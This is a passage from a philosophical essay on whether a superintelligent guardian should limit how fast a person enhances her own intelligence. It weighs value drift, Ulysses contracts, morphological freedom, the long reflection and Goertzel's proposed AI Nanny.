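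Advice is the mildest option. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom grants that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, but he points out that some people already live unworthy human lives. He doesn't think bad choices are generally enough reason to take away the right to choose, and he recommends education and persuasion instead. Yudkowsky is less satisfied with warnings when the danger is mortal. He imagines giving a man named Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred insists. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred with that gift and shooting him. Enhancement might not kill the woman, but the guardian would be carrying it out, so it would be more than a bystander who had failed to talk her out of it.

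### The two routes under three of these rules

With a five-year wait after each doubling, the one-week route takes thirty years, because she has to wait six times. She finishes at about sixty. Pauses that long would reveal many side effects that are as slow to appear as those of the Parkinson's drugs. The rule doesn't change the slow route, where each doubling already takes thirty years, so it doesn't reduce that route's own danger, which is two centuries of ordinary drift.

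A test of understanding would barely delay either route. Suppose she needs a year of study to pass the first examination, and each doubling halves the time she needs to prepare for the next. She would pass all seven in just under two years, preparing for the last in less than six days. If each examination were twice as hard as the one before, she would need a year for each and finish in seven. On the slow route, she would have decades to prepare for each one.

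The stored self gives the most surprising result, because it can block slow enhancement but allow fast enhancement. Suppose the guardian keeps a record of the woman at thirty, and this stored self vetoes further enhancement once fewer than 40 per cent of her values remain. Suppose also, as in earlier examples, that each doubling destroys 10 per cent of her values at either speed, and that 99.999 per cent survive each ordinary day. On the fast route she finishes within the week with about half her values, before the stored self would object. On the slow route she falls below 40 per cent after about 128 years, and the stored self stops her at age 158, with about nineteen times her original capacity.

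Even if slow doublings destroyed none of her values, the slow woman would finish at nearly 230 years old with 48 per cent of them, slightly less than the fast woman has at the end of her week. But the fast woman keeps changing. She falls below 40 per cent about 59 years later, when there is no enhancement left to veto, and has 24 per cent by age 230. To compare the routes fairly, a guardian would have to compare the two women at the same age. If it looks only during the enhancement, it rewards finishing quickly.

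### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

A person can bind her own future by giving a stored self a veto. Some psychiatric patients already do something similar with a Ulysses contract, which asks doctors to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. The case for honouring such a contract is that the illness causes the refusal, and that the patient may well be grateful once she recovers. These reasons don't apply to an enhanced person, who has no illness to recover from and may reason far better than she did when she set up the veto.

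John Stuart Mill thought that a man could not sell himself into slavery, because we respect his free choices for the sake of his freedom, and the sale would end it. A woman who promises at thirty to obey a speed limit for ever gives up much less than a slave does, but her promise raises the same worry because it would still bind her at 200. The political theorist Jon Elster had compared constitutions to Ulysses tied to the mast, but he later stressed that people who write constitutions mostly bind others. If the woman at 200 shares few values with her thirty-year-old self, her promise is closer to binding someone else than to binding herself.

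How long the promise lasts therefore matters. Suppose that on the fast route she promises on Monday to stop on Wednesday and wait a year. The promise binds someone only days older, who differs mainly because of the doublings it was meant to control. Gandhi is in the same position with his limit of five pills, and she has a good claim to the guardian's help in keeping her promise. A 170-year promise also binds a woman who has learned from 170 years of life. The guardian could let long promises lapse every ten years unless she renewed them. This would allow some drift, since she would have changed by the time she decided whether to renew, but it would also let her correct a foolish promise.

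A stored self might have claims too. A file that the guardian never runs is like a very detailed photograph, and it is hard to see how anyone could wrong it. But such a file can't judge anything, so the guardian would have to predict its opinion, which brings back the problems of extrapolation. If the guardian runs the file, it wakes a woman of thirty who remembers asking for enhancement. She learns that somebody else has had it and that she has been woken to judge the result.

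She would probably want to go on living, and on most views of what matters she would have as strong a claim to life as anyone else. But if the guardian let her live, she would change and soon stop being a fixed point of comparison. To keep the standard fixed, the guardian would have to start a new copy from the file for each review and end that copy afterwards. A guardian meant to protect people could hardly do that every thirty years. It could instead let each copy live and start another for the next review, but by the end of the slow route there would be half a dozen extra women, each free to ask for enhancement herself. The sister who declined enhancement is a less exact reference, but consulting her doesn't create another person.

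### The argument for a compulsory limit

A supporter of compulsion could argue as follows:

1. Fast change risks destroying a person's values.
2. The loss may be irreversible.
3. The person can't judge the risk.
4. The guardian can judge it.
5. Waiting costs little when nobody need die.
6. So the guardian should limit the speed, whether or not the person agrees.

A guardian should limit the speed of enhancement only if fast change is riskier than slow change. The evidence on delayed side effects supports pauses of a few years between doublings, but not thirty years.

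The premise about irreversibility is stronger, and it gives the guardian a reason to be cautious at the start, when it knows least. That reason is weaker after two centuries, because a woman whose values have drifted that far may not want her old ones back either.

If the guardian knows that a fast doubling makes one person in ten indifferent to her family, it can tell a woman considering one, and she can decide whether to take the risk. Compulsion is justified only if the guardian knows something it can't explain to her, or if she understands the risk and recklessly ignores it. In the first case, she can't tell a well-founded refusal from a mistaken one. The second case is real but applies only to some people, so it supports a test or a waiting period better than one speed limit for everybody.

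A guardian can predict exactly how a person's values will change and still not know whether the change is a loss. Greater intelligence might help it answer such questions, but its answers would be harder for anyone to check.

The woman loses less by waiting than she would without a guardian, but she still loses something. Suppose each doubling adds the value of one year of her present life to every year she lives afterward, so that a year at the hundredfold level is worth about 7.6 present years to her. Compared with finishing in a week, she loses the equivalent of about 660 present years on the slow schedule and about 94 with five-year pauses.

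Both costs are small if she lives long enough. If she has another 10,000 years to live, and would count the rest of her life as worthless once she had lost her values, the slow schedule is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of losing them by about 0.9 percentage points. The pauses need to reduce it by only about 0.12. If she has another 1,000 years, the figures are about 9 and 1.2. The slow schedule costs seven times as much as the pauses in either case, and it isn't clear that it offers much more protection. The premise therefore supports a limit of some kind, though not one as low as a doubling every thirty years. (These units ignore whatever the lower levels have to offer that the top one doesn't, which would make waiting cheaper.)

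The rule must also exempt medicine. If a limit on changing people delayed treatments for ageing, Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year, would apply again, and no plausible gain in continuity would make up for those deaths.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that a limit would be good for the woman. The conclusion needs another premise, that the guardian may force something on an adult because it is good for her. Most opponents of a compulsory limit reject this premise.

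### The right to change oneself

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, defends a right to modify oneself as one wishes. He derives it from the rights to life and to seek happiness, which he argues are worth little unless people are free to act and control their own bodies. If someone's happiness depends on changing her body, whether by dyeing her hair or changing her sex, she must be free to do it. He also argues that freedom of thought includes the freedom to change one's brain, because thinking depends on the brain. He holds that no social circumstances justify overruling the right. A critic in The New Atlantis describes the idea as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme.

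The right to control one's own body protects people who want to stay as they are as well as people who want to change. Sandberg thinks each group has reason to support the other. If people come to accept this right, governments will find it harder to argue for compulsory improvement. A guardian that claimed authority to slow one person's enhancement for her own good might later claim authority to speed up another's.

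He also argues that an individual who chooses badly suffers for it herself, while a government that chooses badly imposes the result on everyone. This argument is even stronger against a guardian, because no one can escape it by emigrating. A supporter of the limit can answer that the guardian makes far fewer mistakes than a government. That answer is good for questions about side effects but weak for questions about which changes are losses, because there is no agreement on what would count as a mistake.

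In an example from Sandberg, a health official wants to save public money by making everyone with a certain disability take a new cure. Many of them would welcome it, but others have built their lives and identities around the disability and see the suggestion as an attack on their dignity. The official counts the cure as a benefit to all of them. A guardian could make the opposite mistake with enhancement by counting a change as a loss to everyone. If it treats weaker attachments as damage, it will stop a Buddhist monk who has spent his life trying to loosen his. Any measure of loss that applies to everyone will depend on some view of what people ought to care about, and a compulsory limit would hold them to that view for as long as it lasted.

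However, the right protects only against interference, so a guardian could respect it and still decline to enhance the woman within a week. But if the guardian controls the only technology that works, or stops anyone else from offering it, declining to help has the same effect as a ban. Sandberg also limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and excludes deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, where he finds consent harder to establish. The woman wants to change her reasoning, and her motives may change only as a side effect, so it is unclear whether the exception covers her.

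In a later essay, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg looks for limits to the right by asking what it rests on. If it rests on people's autonomy, it can't protect changes that undermine autonomy. If it rests on their interests, it doesn't protect changes that defeat those interests, as permanently reducing one's own intelligence nearly always would. A guardian could use this reasoning to refuse an enhancement that left the woman unable to reconsider her values, but not to refuse one merely because she would come to prefer mathematics to her friends.

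Sandberg adds that people may lose their claim to be acting competently if they handle risk carelessly. He suggests asking whether a self-experimenter would still go ahead if a medical professional could supervise the procedure and provide complete pain relief. Somebody who wants the result would welcome the help, while somebody who wants the pain or the attention might lose interest. The guardian could similarly ask the woman whether she would accept free monitoring during a one-week enhancement. If she wanted the enhancement but refused the monitoring, the guardian would have reason to doubt her judgement.

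The same essay gives a practical reason to let some people go fast. People can't learn what a modification does until someone tries it, so Sandberg sees bodily experiments as a literal case of what Mill called "experiments in living". He thinks the experimenters may owe it to others to record what happens. If the guardian held everyone to a strict limit, it could never learn whether the limit was necessary.

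Many people might also slow down without being forced. Sandberg cites a 2008 survey in which 35 to 54 per cent of students said they would enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, while 13 per cent would enhance empathy and 9 per cent kindness. He infers that most people want to become better at being who they already are. The students were answering a hypothetical question about drugs, and enhancing their memory could change their kindness without their consent. But the survey suggests that many of them would stop and think if credibly warned that an enhancement could make them less kind.

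### When those who change fastest gain power

It is easiest to respect a person's choice of how fast to enhance herself when the choice affects only her. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* considers the extreme case of someone who becomes able to take over the planet. Bostrom thinks anyone who sets out to create such a being must first make sure that it is humane. He is less worried about ordinary inequality. He notes that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already band together to enslave the shortest 10 per cent, and that laws and institutions help explain why they don't.

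That comparison works for small differences. Suppose one person in a thousand doubles in capacity every day while everybody else stays the same, and suppose, crudely, that mental capacity can be added up across people. When the fast group reaches the hundredfold level, it has about 9 per cent of humanity's total capacity. If it continues, it has 99.9 per cent by the twentieth day. Institutions run by everybody else might cope with a group that has 9 per cent of the total, but they could hardly control one that has 99.9 per cent.

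Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a slower danger that could arise without any attack. He imagines a world of competing minds, many of them running on computers. Minds that spend time on humour, love or hobbies lose ground to minds that only work. Some may find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. Each step could be voluntary, and the people who refused would gradually lose influence. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could change which kinds of mind have the advantage.

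Because a guardian is close to being a singleton, it can deal with competition without slowing anyone down. It could guarantee everybody's income, safety and vote, and tax whatever the fastest people gain from their lead. Then no one would have to enhance themselves to keep their house. Someone whose friends have all moved on might still feel pressure to follow, because taxes can't make up for that loss. But that is a reason for the guardian to help them find company, and perhaps not much of a reason to hold back their friends.

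Competition justifies a compulsory limit when the guardian might lose control. If a person outgrew the guardian within a month, it could no longer protect others from her, so it would have to stop her before she reached that level or make sure in advance that she was safe, as Bostrom requires. This reason for a limit doesn't depend on her own values. She could double her abilities every day up to any level the guardian can comfortably manage, but she could not go beyond that level at any speed.

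People who can rewrite themselves may also use that power to stop changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's paper in Forethought's 2025 Better Futures series, considers people who deliberately fix their present beliefs and values. A zealot could make his faith unshakeable. A guardian that limits only change would not stop him, because he would pass every test for continuity. If he had also become powerful, he could impose those values on others for a very long time.

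### Slowing a whole civilisation

Some writers would have humanity as a whole slow down. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what it wants before doing anything it can't undo. Ord applies this idea to enhancement in *The Precipice* (2020). He allows that the best future may involve improving human biology or letting people take many different forms. But if people did this too early, they might lose what was most valuable about humanity before they understood it, or divide into groups that no longer shared any aims.

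The long reflection, unlike a speed limit, aims to keep humanity from settling its future prematurely. One woman who enhances herself within a week settles very little of that future, and she could help the reflection by showing others what enhancement does. A ban on rapid enhancement would make more sense if most people were about to follow her.

The reflection also faces a version of her problem. Making some of the participants cleverer might help them reflect better, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions they are supposed to answer first. Unenhanced participants may be too limited to answer it, while enhanced ones may answer it from values that the rest of humanity doesn't share. If the reflection lasts for centuries, the participants' values will drift even without enhancement.

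Hanson objected to the long reflection in 2021, partly because holding everyone back for so long would take a very powerful world government. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he also says that, paradoxically, people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a guardian, which he calls an AI Nanny. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggests that it might be the best way to reach a Singularity that accords with human values. The Singularity is the transformation that would follow once machines became far more intelligent than people. *Nanny AI*, a reference page by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963 on the forum LessWrong, lists his suggested components, which include an AI only mildly more intelligent than humans and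 a global surveillance network. Another of Goertzel's conditions is that the Nanny hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, the same length as the woman's slow schedule.

The Nanny would mainly hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, whereas the guardian is already superintelligent and would hold back people. *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any powerful AI safe. The scenario with the woman assumes that somebody has solved them. That removes the best reason for a Nanny, because humanity no longer has to wait for a safe superintelligence.

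*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an AI Nanny that could delay the Singularity for a set time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently. A guardian could limit fast enhancement in the same three ways. A set time is easy to check, but the guardian might know enough long before it expires, or still know too little when it does. A condition such as "until 3,000 volunteers have lived at this level for five years" fits the purpose better, although somebody has to judge whether the volunteers are well. A permanent limit would need a much stronger argument than any considered so far, since most of the reasons for waiting depend on ignorance that waiting should reduce.

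### Rules that are hard to remove

In the 2004 paper on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky argues that designers shouldn't build such rules into an AI, and that the rules should come from people's extrapolated wishes instead. Rules about how people are to live add complexity, and they are guesses about what people will want. A well-designed AI should be able to work them out for itself. If designers leave a rule out, people can add it later, but a rule built into the structure may block the process that would remove it. Yudkowsky expects that people will eventually want something like a bill of rights, but he says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

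A speed limit could easily become permanent, because it would keep people close to the values they held when they approved it. Anyone who might have outgrown the limit and argued against it would take a long time to reach that point under it. Its supporters could then cite general agreement as evidence that the limit was right.

But letting everyone choose their own speed is also hard to undo. Yudkowsky makes a similar point against giving each person's own extrapolated wishes sole authority from the start. He argues that humanity acting together could later hand decisions over to individuals, but individuals who began with sole authority could never go back to a common rule. Likewise, if the guardian starts with no limit and a billion people finish their enhancement within a week, it will be too late the next year for humanity to decide that they should go slowly. If the guardian starts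 with a limit that expires, people can still decide either way.

This favours a short limit that lapses by default over a long one that people must campaign to remove. A five-year pause after each doubling would also be simple and predictable, as Yudkowsky wants such rules to be. If a guardian instead studied the woman's feelings for her sister and then decided whether she could continue, she could never tell in advance what it would allow, even if its decisions were usually better.

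Yudkowsky's position doesn't require a long wait, because the guardian might be able to extrapolate people's wishes in a day and could then drop, keep or replace its temporary limit. If the extrapolation gave no clear answer, as Hibbard and others expect, the limit would stay in force while people argued, and they would have to decide for themselves whether to renew it.
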